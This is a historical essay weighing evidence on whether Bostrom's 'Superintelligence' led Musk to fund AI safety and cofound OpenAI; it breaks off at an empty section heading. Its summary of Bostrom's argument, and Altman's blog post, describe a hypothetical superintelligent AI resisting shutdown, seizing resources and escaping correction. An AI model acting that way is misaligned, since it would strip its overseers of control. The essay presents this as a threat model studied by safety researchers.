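# Did Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" lead Elon Musk to fund AI safety and cofound OpenAI?

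## The August 2014 tweet and the story built on it

In August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended a new book on Twitter, "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies" by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether or not their makers intend it. In December 2015, he cofounded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory and later made ChatGPT.

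People often describe these events as a single causal chain in which Musk read the book, became alarmed, funded safety research and then helped found OpenAI. Some who share Bostrom's worries conclude that, if this account is right, a book written to make the world careful about AI helped create one of the companies racing to build it, and perhaps Bostrom should not have published it when he did.

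### Bostrom and his book

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI. According to his own biography, *Media resources and contact information*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research institute at Oxford, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He was writing about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as early as 2001. According to Ough (2025) in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, "Superintelligence" began as a book on catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it took over the project.

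By "superintelligence" Bostrom means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) sets out his argument. Bostrom thinks AI is the most likely route to superintelligence, because people can copy, edit and add memory and processing power to software far more easily than to a brain. A machine that could improve itself might go quickly from human level to well beyond it. In this argument, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a very able machine could have almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that almost any final goal gives a machine the same intermediate goals of preserving itself, keeping its final goal unchanged, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. It therefore has reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and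 to take what people need to live. Giving it a kind goal wouldn't easily solve this, because the machine would do what its makers asked for even if they had meant something else. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, gives the example of a machine told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Once such a machine had more power than people, nobody could correct it, so its makers have to solve the problem of control before they build it.

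Brundage found this persuasive on the whole, though he reported serious doubts about the speed of the process. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might limit machines, as it perhaps limits human minds. Brundage also complained that newspaper critics kept missing the practical point. Even if superintelligence is far off, Bostrom's case for starting research now holds as long as controlling it is hard enough to require an early start.

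Much of this was older than the book. The New Yorker's 2015 profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credits Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought, but does not find "Superintelligence" deeply original. Brundage lists conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that had covered the same ground less well. The book's influence is therefore hard to trace, because a person who held Bostrom's views in August 2014 could have met them in his earlier papers, in other writers' work, or in conversation.

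### Three tweets

On Saturday 2 August 2014, American time, Musk tweeted: "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." Scripps News's *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* gives the day of the week, and Live Science's *Elon Musk* gives the date. Many articles, such as Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, embed a copy of the tweet dated 3 August. The difference is probably due to time zones.

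TechYes' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reproduces this tweet and two related ones. In one of those two, Musk wrote that James Barrat's "Our Final Invention" was "also worth reading" on the subject of AI risk. In the other, he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Musk feared that humanity might play the same role for superintelligent machines.

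Retellings usually omit the tweet about Barrat, though it bears directly on whether Bostrom's book influenced Musk. The book by Barrat, a documentary maker, had been on sale in the US since October 2013, ten months before the tweet. It argues, much as Bostrom does, that AI systems will seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their makers intended them to do.

When Musk tweeted in August 2014, "Superintelligence" was not yet on sale in American shops. The British edition had come out on 3 July, and ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gave 1 September as the American release date. Musk may have had a British or advance copy, but no known source shows which it was, when he got it or who sent it. He also did not write in the tweet that he had finished the book. He and Bostrom were both advisers to the Centre for the Study of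 Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) records only that Musk had "referenced" a board member's book. The shared connection makes it plausible that Musk got the book privately, but does not show that he did.

### How a recommendation became a cause

Within days, reporters credited the book with Musk's concern about AI, a link his tweet had not made. ABC News said his comments "came after reading" the book. Raw Story said he was still reading it and was "apparently convinced" that the problem needed more attention. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* went further, saying "Clearly, the book had a deep impact", and cited as evidence the boot-loader tweet that Musk posted afterwards. Yet the same article quotes warnings that Musk gave on CNBC in June, before the book was on sale anywhere.

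Press reports gradually began to state the guess as fact. In October 2014, after Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon", The Christian Science Monitor remarked in *Will the machines take over?* that he had "apparently done some heavy reading of late". By May 2015, The Register was running an interview with Bostrom under the unhedged headline *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*. The headline made a stronger claim than anything in the interview. The interviewer cited the August tweet in support but quoted nothing from Musk about where his fear came from. Bostrom declined to predict doom and told The Register that "both outcomes are on the table", the extremely good and the extremely bad.

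Musk plainly helped make "Superintelligence" famous. The Register reported that Bostrom was perhaps best known for the book, "particularly since" Musk had mentioned it. In an October 2014 comment collected in HackerNews Readings, a commenter thanks Musk for the recommendation. The Future of Humanity Institute put a trimmed version of the tweet on its own page for the book, beneath praise from Bill Gates, and left out the mention of nukes. Musk's name and the book's have been linked ever since, which makes it easy to assume that the book had a comparable effect on him.

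Writers who knew the subject well tended to be more careful about causation. Brundage wrote in his review that Musk's $10 million was for the kind of research Bostrom had called for, and that $1.5 million of it would go to a centre led by Bostrom. He did not write that the book had prompted the gift. The New Yorker reported that Musk "promoted the book on Twitter". A decade later, Ough wrote that Musk praised the book publicly and soon became a donor to FHI, but did not say that one led to the other.

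Reference works and publishers' notes vary more. The Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*, as it stood in January 2021, has the weakest wording, saying that the book "was recommended by Elon Musk and Bill Gates among others". *Nick Bostrom*, the author biography on the publisher Iztok-Zapad's site, makes a much stronger claim, that Bostrom's work and his concern about existential risk have "brought both Elon Musk and Bill Gates to similar thinking". The two texts share other sentences almost word for word, so they probably have a common source. If so, the claim about Musk and Gates was either strengthened or weakened in copying. Neither passage contains new evidence about Musk.

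The strongest version of the story comes from an anonymous user of Product Hunt, a product review site, who wrote that Musk himself "credits his interest in the dangers in AI" to reading the book. Such a statement from Musk would be stronger evidence than any of the headlines above, but the reviewer did not quote one and instead pointed to a panel on which Musk and Bostrom had appeared together.

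The same reasoning would support other origin stories. According to the publisher's page for Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Musk named it one of five books everyone should read about the future, so if recommending a book proved that it had changed his mind, Barrat would have as good a claim as Bostrom. Fortune (2023) reported another candidate from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which is a favourite of Musk's. The novel is about a lunar colony run by a computer that becomes self-aware, and Isaacson presents it as exploring a question that became central to Musk's life, whether AI will protect humanity or threaten it.

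### Three claims inside one story

The popular account combines three claims: that the book made Musk fear AI, that this fear led him to give the $10 million, and that it led him to cofound OpenAI. Any of them could be true without the others. Musk might already have feared AI for years when he read the book, and given the money because of that earlier fear. Or the book might have alarmed him, but something else led him to start a laboratory. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reproduces a passage by Isaacson that does not mention Bostrom. In it, Musk turns to Sam Altman, his future cofounder, because Larry Page of Google did not share his concern, and the new laboratory is meant to counter Google's growing dominance.

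*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the arguments of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, rather than the book itself, with persuading Musk that there was something to worry about. According to the essay, Musk decided to act only when Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that a colony on Mars would be no refuge from AI.

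Showing that the book made Musk afraid requires evidence of his views before and after he read it. His public remarks from the months and years before August 2014 supply the earlier evidence. The best later evidence would be a letter or email from that summer in which he told someone what the book had changed. A later interview in which he named it as the turning point would also count, with some allowance for memory. The tweet has the advantage of dating from the time, but it shows only that he approved of the book, and people often recommend books they already agree with.

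Checking the claim about the $10 million requires different documents: the correspondence between Musk and those who asked him for money, his statements when he announced the gift, and the recollections of people who were present. Paying for safety research is just what a reader convinced by Bostrom might do, which gives the claim some support. But the gift would fit equally well if Musk had taken the same argument from Barrat or from a conversation.

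OpenAI is the hardest of the three. It had several founders, so the evidence has to cover their reasons as well as Musk's. This means looking at the emails in which they planned it, the public announcement, and what they said afterwards. Bostrom warns about building superintelligent machines and gives readers reasons to solve the control problem first, so anyone who credits the book with OpenAI's founding has to explain how that warning led to starting a rival laboratory. The LessWrong essay argues that OpenAI made things worse by Bostrom's own standards, because a second strong laboratory makes a race more likely and a team in a race cuts corners on safety.

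Private letters deserve the most weight because the writers were not addressing the public, though someone asking for money or recruiting a partner is still trying to persuade. Public statements from the time come next. Later testimony can be detailed, but people reshape their motives in hindsight, and founders who have since fallen out have an interest in how the events are described. Even good evidence that the book influenced Musk doesn't show what he would have done if Bostrom had never written it.

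The popular story relies most on the order of events, which is the weakest evidence for it. Musk tweeted about the book in August 2014, donated to AI safety in January 2015 and cofounded OpenAI that December. This is what we would expect if the book prompted his actions, but also if he was already worried about AI and both read the book and spent his money for that reason. The order of events is more useful for ruling causes out, because any fear Musk voiced before he could have read "Superintelligence" cannot have come from the book.

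## What Musk had heard, said and done about AI before the book

Before "Superintelligence" went on sale, Musk was already worried about AI and was investing in AI companies partly to watch them. The earliest evidence is a 2012 conversation that people described only years later, and the best evidence is a television interview from June 2014.

### The lunch at SpaceX

In 2010 Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, cofounded DeepMind in London. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Two years later he met Musk at a conference and visited him at SpaceX's rocket factory, where they talked in the canteen.

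Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography, gives one version of what Musk and Hassabis said. Musk said he was building rockets to reach Mars because a settlement there might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a general collapse on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right. He promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

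*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), gives a slightly different account of the same lunch. Musk wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk was speechless, because he had not thought of that danger, and soon invested to be closer to the technology. In this account, AI is a reason to doubt that a Mars settlement would save anyone, whereas in Isaacson's it is one more reason to have one.

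According to a *Book review* on LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, "The Infinity Machine", describes Musk bragging about his DeepMind stake to Larry Page of Google, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Isaacson also reports that Musk told Page about DeepMind, a few weeks after the lunch, but adds that Musk came to raise the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively. Musk could have been both proud of the investment and frightened of the technology.

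All these accounts depend on what people remembered a decade or more later. They are also not fully independent, because Hassabis spoke to Isaacson, the Times reporters and Mallaby. The story of how he silenced Musk also flatters him. Isaacson dates Musk's quarrel with Page over AI to a birthday party in 2013, but Metz and colleagues date it to one in 2015, so the quarrel is poor evidence of what Musk thought before the book.

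The investment is better supported, since Musk confirmed it on television in 2014. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run when he invested in DeepMind. That is consistent with the story that a conversation shook him, but strong curiosity about the technology would also explain it.

### The attempt to keep DeepMind from Google

Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to the Times. A year later, Musk learned that Page was planning to buy DeepMind. Isaacson reports that Musk and his friend Luke Nosek, a cofounder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Their effort failed, and Google's purchase became public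 in January 2014. The Times gives the price as $650 million.

Mallaby treats this as an attempt by Musk to buy DeepMind himself, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". In a passage the LessWrong reviewer quotes, Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. It also looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, who had stopped investing in the company by late 2012.

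Isaacson says Musk was motivated by fear of what Page would do with AI, and Mallaby adds rivalry as a motive. The evidence doesn't settle how much each mattered. On either account, Musk thought at least six months before Bostrom's book came out that it mattered a great deal who controlled a leading AI laboratory. But he was afraid of the wrong owner, whereas Bostrom's main concern was that a superintelligent machine might be beyond any owner's control.

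In March 2014, two months after losing DeepMind to Google, Musk invested in another AI company, the Californian startup Vicarious. Its other backers included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the actor Ashton Kutcher. BGR, a technology news site, found little public information about its work beyond a statement on its website that it was seeking "human-level intelligence in vision, language, and motor control". This aim was much like DeepMind's.

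### The CNBC interview of 17 June 2014

In a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014, Julia Boorstin asked Musk about his investment in Vicarious, since he made almost no investments outside his own businesses. He replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and that he was not really after a return. He said he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he thought it could have a dangerous outcome.

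Her colleague Kelly Evans asked what the danger was. Musk mentioned films such as "Terminator", in which a military computer system turns on humanity. Evans objected that those were films and asked what anyone could do. "I don't know," Musk said. When Boorstin returned to Vicarious, Musk described its work as essentially emulating the human brain. He pointed out that the people who built the AI in "Terminator" had not expected it to turn out as it did, and quoted Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. He also said people should try to make sure that "the outcomes are good, not bad" (Fortune, 2017).

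Musk also said that the first people could go to Mars in 10 to 12 years, and Evans suggested escaping there if the machines rose up. Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," according to Entrepreneur, which reported the interview the next day.

This is much better evidence than the stories about the lunch. It has a date, CNBC recorded it, and nobody yet had a reason to fit it into an account of how OpenAI began. The British edition of "Superintelligence" came out 16 days later. Boorstin had asked a business question, and Musk brought up danger himself. He also said he had invested in AI because he wanted to watch it. His first such investment, in DeepMind, was about two years earlier.

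Musk might have read an advance copy by then. No known evidence rules this out, but an advance copy in the spring of 2014 could not explain why he had already invested in DeepMind or tried to stop Google from buying it. (Barrat's book also came too late to explain the first investment.) Musk also doesn't sound in the interview as if he had just read Bostrom. His example is a Hollywood film, and when Evans asks what to do, he doesn't mention the research that Bostrom calls for.

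By August he was tweeting about "digital superintelligence" and comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The change in vocabulary may be a sign that Bostrom's book gave him arguments and terms for a fear he already had. This is weak evidence, because he was also recommending Barrat's book that month, and people talk differently on television and on Twitter.

There is some reason to doubt Musk's stated motive. An investor in a risky technology may like to say he is there to watch for its dangers. Musk's small stake in DeepMind had not let him stop its sale, and his money helped these companies build the technology he said he feared. Fortune accepted his explanation and wrote that worry had driven him to invest in DeepMind. But even if he exaggerated the motive, he voiced the fear before the book went on sale.

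Musk's remark about Mars closely resembles the argument that Metz and colleagues attribute to Hassabis at the 2012 lunch, that machines might follow people to Mars. If Musk was repeating Hassabis, the interview supports an account that otherwise rests only on people's memories. But people who knew the CNBC line may have worked it into their recollections of the lunch. Musk could also have thought of the retort himself after Evans brought up Mars. The resemblance makes the Times version somewhat more credible but can't confirm it.

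Musk has since given the same general account under oath. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, he said he had had "extreme concerns" about AI for "a long time", the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. His testimony adds little, because he gave it 12 years after the book came out, appearing sincerely concerned helped his case, and "a long time" could start before or after the book.

### When Musk joined CSER

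Musk had a more direct link to Bostrom through CSER, the Cambridge centre that both men advised. Going by the available dates, he is unlikely to have joined early enough to encounter Bostrom's views there years before the book.

In late October 2014, CSER wrote that Musk had joined its advisory board "several months ago". He had joined by 1 September, when the University of Auckland's blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) listed him among the advisers. CSER's undated welcome notice mentions that he had already highlighted the potential risks of advanced AI, which suggests that the notice came after the CNBC interview.

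It is harder to say whether he joined before or after his tweet about Bostrom. When CSER reported the tweet on 5 August, it called Bostrom a board member but introduced Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX. A small research centre would normally mention that someone so famous was its adviser, so he may not have joined yet, or the centre may not have been ready to announce it. But "several months" before late October fits June or July better than late August. The evidence only narrows the date to the summer of 2014.

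If Musk joined CSER's board after the tweet, his place on it cannot explain how he got a copy of the book, and the tweet may have been one of the reasons CSER wanted him. Whichever came first, joining CSER cannot explain his investment in DeepMind, which he had made about two years earlier.

### Whether Bostrom's ideas reached Musk by another route

Musk's fear of AI could still have come indirectly from Bostrom. Some people who were close to DeepMind from the start shared Bostrom's concerns and could have read his earlier papers. On this view, the ideas in the book had alarmed Musk before it was published.

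The best-documented route to Musk begins with Yudkowsky, who was warning about advanced AI well before most researchers took the subject seriously. According to Metz and colleagues, all three founders of DeepMind were connected to Yudkowsky, and he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Thiel was already funding this kind of work. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that his foundation has given $1.6 million to MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute.

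Hassabis told the Times that he spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million. The firm had also invested in SpaceX, and Hassabis met Musk about two years later at a conference that Thiel's fund organised.

So Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find the investor whose circle connected Hassabis to Musk. But these introductions and payments don't show where Hassabis got the warning he gave at lunch. He may have taken it from Yudkowsky, Bostrom's papers, his own cofounders or science fiction, or worked it out himself. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd", the people who expected runaway machine intelligence, but that he shared their assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Bostrom had introduced that term years before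 "Superintelligence" to describe a single agency with control over the world's most important decisions. But the word here is Mallaby's, written in 2026, so it doesn't show that Hassabis had read Bostrom.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a cofounder of CSER, was also an investor in DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Musk, also an investor, might have heard about AI risk from him, but there is no known record of such a conversation before the book. By early May 2014, three of CSER's advisers, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, had joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in publicly calling for more research on the possible risks of AI, as Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) reported. Anyone who followed technology news could have come across such warnings that spring.

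Arguments of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky made had therefore quite likely reached Musk by 2014, probably through Hassabis. Their ideas deserve some credit, or some blame, for his fear, but that doesn't support the claim about the book. If Bostrom had delayed "Superintelligence" by a year, Hassabis would still have had lunch at SpaceX, and Musk would still have invested in DeepMind, tried to keep it from Google and told CNBC that AI was dangerous. The book could still have affected what he did about the danger. In June 2014 he told Evans that he didn't know what could be done, and seven months later he pledged $10 million for research on it.

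## How the $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute came about

By October 2014 Musk had at least a partial idea of what to do about AI. On Friday 24 October he spoke at an MIT aerospace symposium. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* records that, after about an hour on space exploration, an audience member asked whether he had any plans to go into AI. Musk replied that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". According to Silicon Republic, he added that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight. Then he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and most of the press reported little else. The Christian Science Monitor also quoted him as saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the "Space Odyssey" series, would be "like a puppy dog" next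 to what was possible.

These remarks go further than his August tweet, which compared AI with nuclear weapons, because he now guessed that AI was the greatest threat of all. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, thought he had spoken with unusual force. "Existential threat" is close to Bostrom's term, existential risk, and Musk may have picked up the phrase from "Superintelligence". But he could also have picked it up from CSER, which has "existential risk" in its name and which he was advising by October, or from a second group with similar concerns that he had been talking to for weeks. His remedy doesn't point clearly to Bostrom either, since Musk asked for regulators and Bostrom wanted research on how to control superintelligent machines.

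### Tegmark's approach to Musk

The second group was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had founded that spring. His cofounders were his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn of CSER. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives the fullest account of how they came to know Musk.

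FLI held its first meeting at Tegmark's house on 15 March 2014, more than three months before "Superintelligence" came out. The about 30 people who came broadly agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI safety a normal part of AI research. Tegmark then planned a conference where leading AI researchers could agree on specific projects. He hoped the conference would also persuade somebody to fund the work, since government funding agencies had given it essentially nothing.

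Tegmark writes that Musk "appeared on our radar" with his tweet recommending Bostrom's book. Tegmark contacted him, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, to come to the conference and possibly to fund a research programme that FLI would announce there. So they were discussing the gift by about late August or early September 2014. Tegmark doesn't say which of them brought up money.

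The book prompted Musk to tweet, and the tweet alerted Tegmark to a very rich man who was worried about AI. This is the best-documented link between the book and the $10 million, but it doesn't depend on the book having changed Musk's mind. It would have happened even if Musk had held the same fear for years, or had read only the first chapter.

Tegmark could also have found Musk in other ways. Musk had already voiced his fears on CNBC, and he recommended Barrat's book at about the same time as Bostrom's. Tallinn and Musk had both invested in DeepMind, and Tegmark was an adviser to CSER. FLI and Musk would probably have met before long. It is much less certain that they would have met in time for a January announcement, because Tegmark needed the autumn to work out the plan with him.

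They first met in person backstage at MIT in October, a few minutes after Musk's talk. They discussed the project, but Musk hadn't yet committed to a gift and didn't announce one at MIT.

On 27 December, a week before the conference, Musk almost backed out. When Tegmark reached him by phone, Musk said, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would press on while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark argued for the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. After the call dropped, Musk emailed to say that the documents looked fine and that he would give "$5M over three years". He added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

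Nearly five months after the tweet, Musk still doubted that paying for safety research would do any good. This counts against the simplest version of the popular story, in which he read Bostrom and then paid for what Bostrom recommended. According to Tegmark, a conversation about the state of the field overcame Musk's doubt. Tegmark has an interest in remembering his own arguments as decisive, and he was writing more than two years later. But he quotes the email directly, and he doesn't mention the book as an influence on Musk in his account of their dealings after the August tweet.

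### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark's team gave it the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". CSER helped organise it, and Tallinn paid for it, so guests attended free. FLI kept journalists out, partly because of how they had covered Musk's remarks at MIT, and forbade participants to reveal who had said what.

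The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk both spoke on the afternoon of Sunday 4 January in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the rapid self-improvement that Bostrom's book describes. Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, also spoke, and Yudkowsky was on the panel.

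All three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) attended and were on the organising committee, and Hassabis gave a talk on the Sunday morning. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a list of participants with short biographies, includes Luke Nosek, who had tried with Musk to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Scott Phoenix and Dileep George of Vicarious. Musk was therefore with people who had known about his interest in AI since before the book came out. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a cofounder of OpenAI, was there too. Sam Altman is not on the list or in the caption to the group photograph, although some people trace the idea for OpenAI to this meeting.

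Musk was due to announce his gift at the end of the Sunday session. Fifteen minutes before Tegmark had to leave for the session, Musk's assistant called to say Musk might not be able to go through with the announcement. SpaceX was two days from an important rocket launch, and its staff didn't want other news about Musk to compete with it. As a compromise, they agreed that Musk would announce a large donation without giving the amount, and that everyone present would keep it secret until after the launch. He made the announcement on stage, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky still in their seats from the panel.

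The participants also circulated an open letter, which almost all signed. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and came with a longer document listing research problems. Musk tweeted a link to the letter on 11 January. More than 8,000 people had signed by the time Tegmark wrote his book, and the signature count on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later passed 11,000.

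The letter did not make Bostrom's argument about human extinction, and Tegmark considered "pitfalls" its most alarming word. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* reasonably called it "a pretty bloodless affair". Some newspapers nevertheless treated it as a warning of a robot uprising.

### "I agree with them"

FLI disclosed the size of the gift on 15 January 2015. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) carried the announcement the same day. In the announcement, Musk pointed to the many leading researchers who now considered AI safety important. "I agree with them," he said, so he was committing $10 million.

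Taken at face value, this explanation credits the researchers and leaves out the book. It is the only reason Musk gave in the announcement at the time, so it deserves more weight than explanations in later headlines. CSER (2015) likewise placed the gift after Musk's participation in the conference and didn't mention "Superintelligence", although Bostrom was one of its advisers.

But the researchers' letter can't be the whole cause, because Musk offered the money on 27 December, before the conference began and before the participants had signed anything. He had been considering it since about the end of the summer. He may have known that Tegmark was winning researchers over, and that may have reassured him, but he can't have been responding to a consensus that they hadn't yet announced. "I agree with them" also suggests that he already held the opinion and was glad they shared it.

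The statement also suited FLI. Tegmark wanted AI researchers to feel that safety was their own subject, and he thought that talk of demons had set this back. It was far more useful to him for Musk to say he was following the experts than to say a philosopher had frightened him. Musk's silence about the book is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't matter to him, especially since people who announce gifts rarely list everything that led to them.

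### Whether the book brought the researchers together

The book could have affected the gift indirectly, by persuading the researchers whom Musk said he agreed with. Some evidence for this comes from Tegmark, who writes that the book "further fueled the growing public debate" in the autumn of 2014, while he was ringing researchers to invite them to the conference. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was also involved, and lists organising the conference and writing its technical agenda among its activities. This probably refers to the work of Daniel Dewey, an FHI fellow whom Tegmark thanks for helping to draft the list of research problems.

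The evidence on the other side is stronger. Tegmark says the debate had already begun in the spring, after he published an article with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, though he may overrate the article because he cowrote it. FLI had also chosen its goal by then. Tegmark adds that the earlier work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had little effect on most mainstream AI researchers, and that many of those who did worry kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. He gives Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard textbook on AI, the main credit for recruiting leading researchers. When the two first met, in Paris in June 2014, Russell told Tegmark that progress in AI itself had convinced him that human-level machines were a real possibility this century.

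Other organisers had been thinking about the subject for some time. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main professional association. If the accounts of his lunch with Musk are right, Hassabis had been warning about superintelligent machines since 2012.

*Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the open letter as printed in AI Magazine, lists ten authors, and Bostrom is not among them. Five of the ten were from DeepMind or Vicarious, the two AI companies Musk had invested in before "Superintelligence" came out. None of the ten is known to have said that the book was why they took part. The book probably made the conference more topical, and it may have made some invitations easier to accept. It may also have put off researchers who disliked the publicity. But the conference had its purpose and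 several of its main backers without the book.

### Where the money went

A week after the announcement, FLI invited researchers to apply for grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total. Musk's gift was to pay for more than one round, and Open Philanthropy, a Californian grant-making organisation, reports that the first was limited to $6 million. Musk's money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made it almost impossible to spend the full amount if any winning project was shorter than that.

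Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would otherwise have to turn down good proposals, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. A panel of AI professors and other researchers made the final choices in late June, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced grants of nearly $7 million to 37 projects.

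The projects varied widely. Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led work on how an AI system could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received money to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford received money to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. A study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, won a grant for research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, which is close to the central problem in Bostrom's book.

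The largest grant, $1.5 million (about £1 million), went to FHI and CSER for a joint centre on AI policy. Bostrom said it would study the long-term effects of AI and the strategic consequences of systems that exceed human abilities in most areas. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the money would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on such questions. The university added that this growth "follows" Bostrom's bestselling book, which Musk had endorsed. The wording suggests that the book was the cause, but the university, like the newspapers the year before, gave only the order of events. Bostrom more modestly said that there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk had "characteristically" decided to do something about it.

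The grant shows that Musk's money supported Bostrom's work and that the reviewers thought well of it, but it reveals little about why Musk gave the money. The panel chose the centre through an open competition about six months after he made his pledge, and about four-fifths of the total went to other people. If Musk had mainly wanted to reward Bostrom for a book that changed his mind, he could have given the $10 million directly to FHI. FHI was also one of the few institutes already working on the subject, so any large fund for AI safety would probably have paid for some of its research, whatever the donor's motive.

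## How OpenAI was founded and what its founders said about why

In February 2015, while researchers were applying for grants from Musk's $10 million, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups and advises their founders. Ten months later, he and Musk launched OpenAI as its co-chairs.

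In the post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called "Superintelligence" an excellent book and "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Much of the post's argument also appears in Bostrom's work. Altman wrote that a machine could kill everyone without being evil, because it might pursue some other goal with resources that people need. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. He also thought that self-preservation would serve many goals, and that progress might look slow and "then all of a sudden go vertical".

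But Altman mentioned the book only in brackets, after the word "Incidentally", and didn't write that it had changed his mind. He drew on his own time as a student in Stanford's AI lab to explain why programs do things their makers didn't intend. The post is still better evidence of Bostrom's influence than Musk's tweet, because Altman ranked the book above everything else he had seen and made a similar argument at length.

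### From Altman's proposal to the launch

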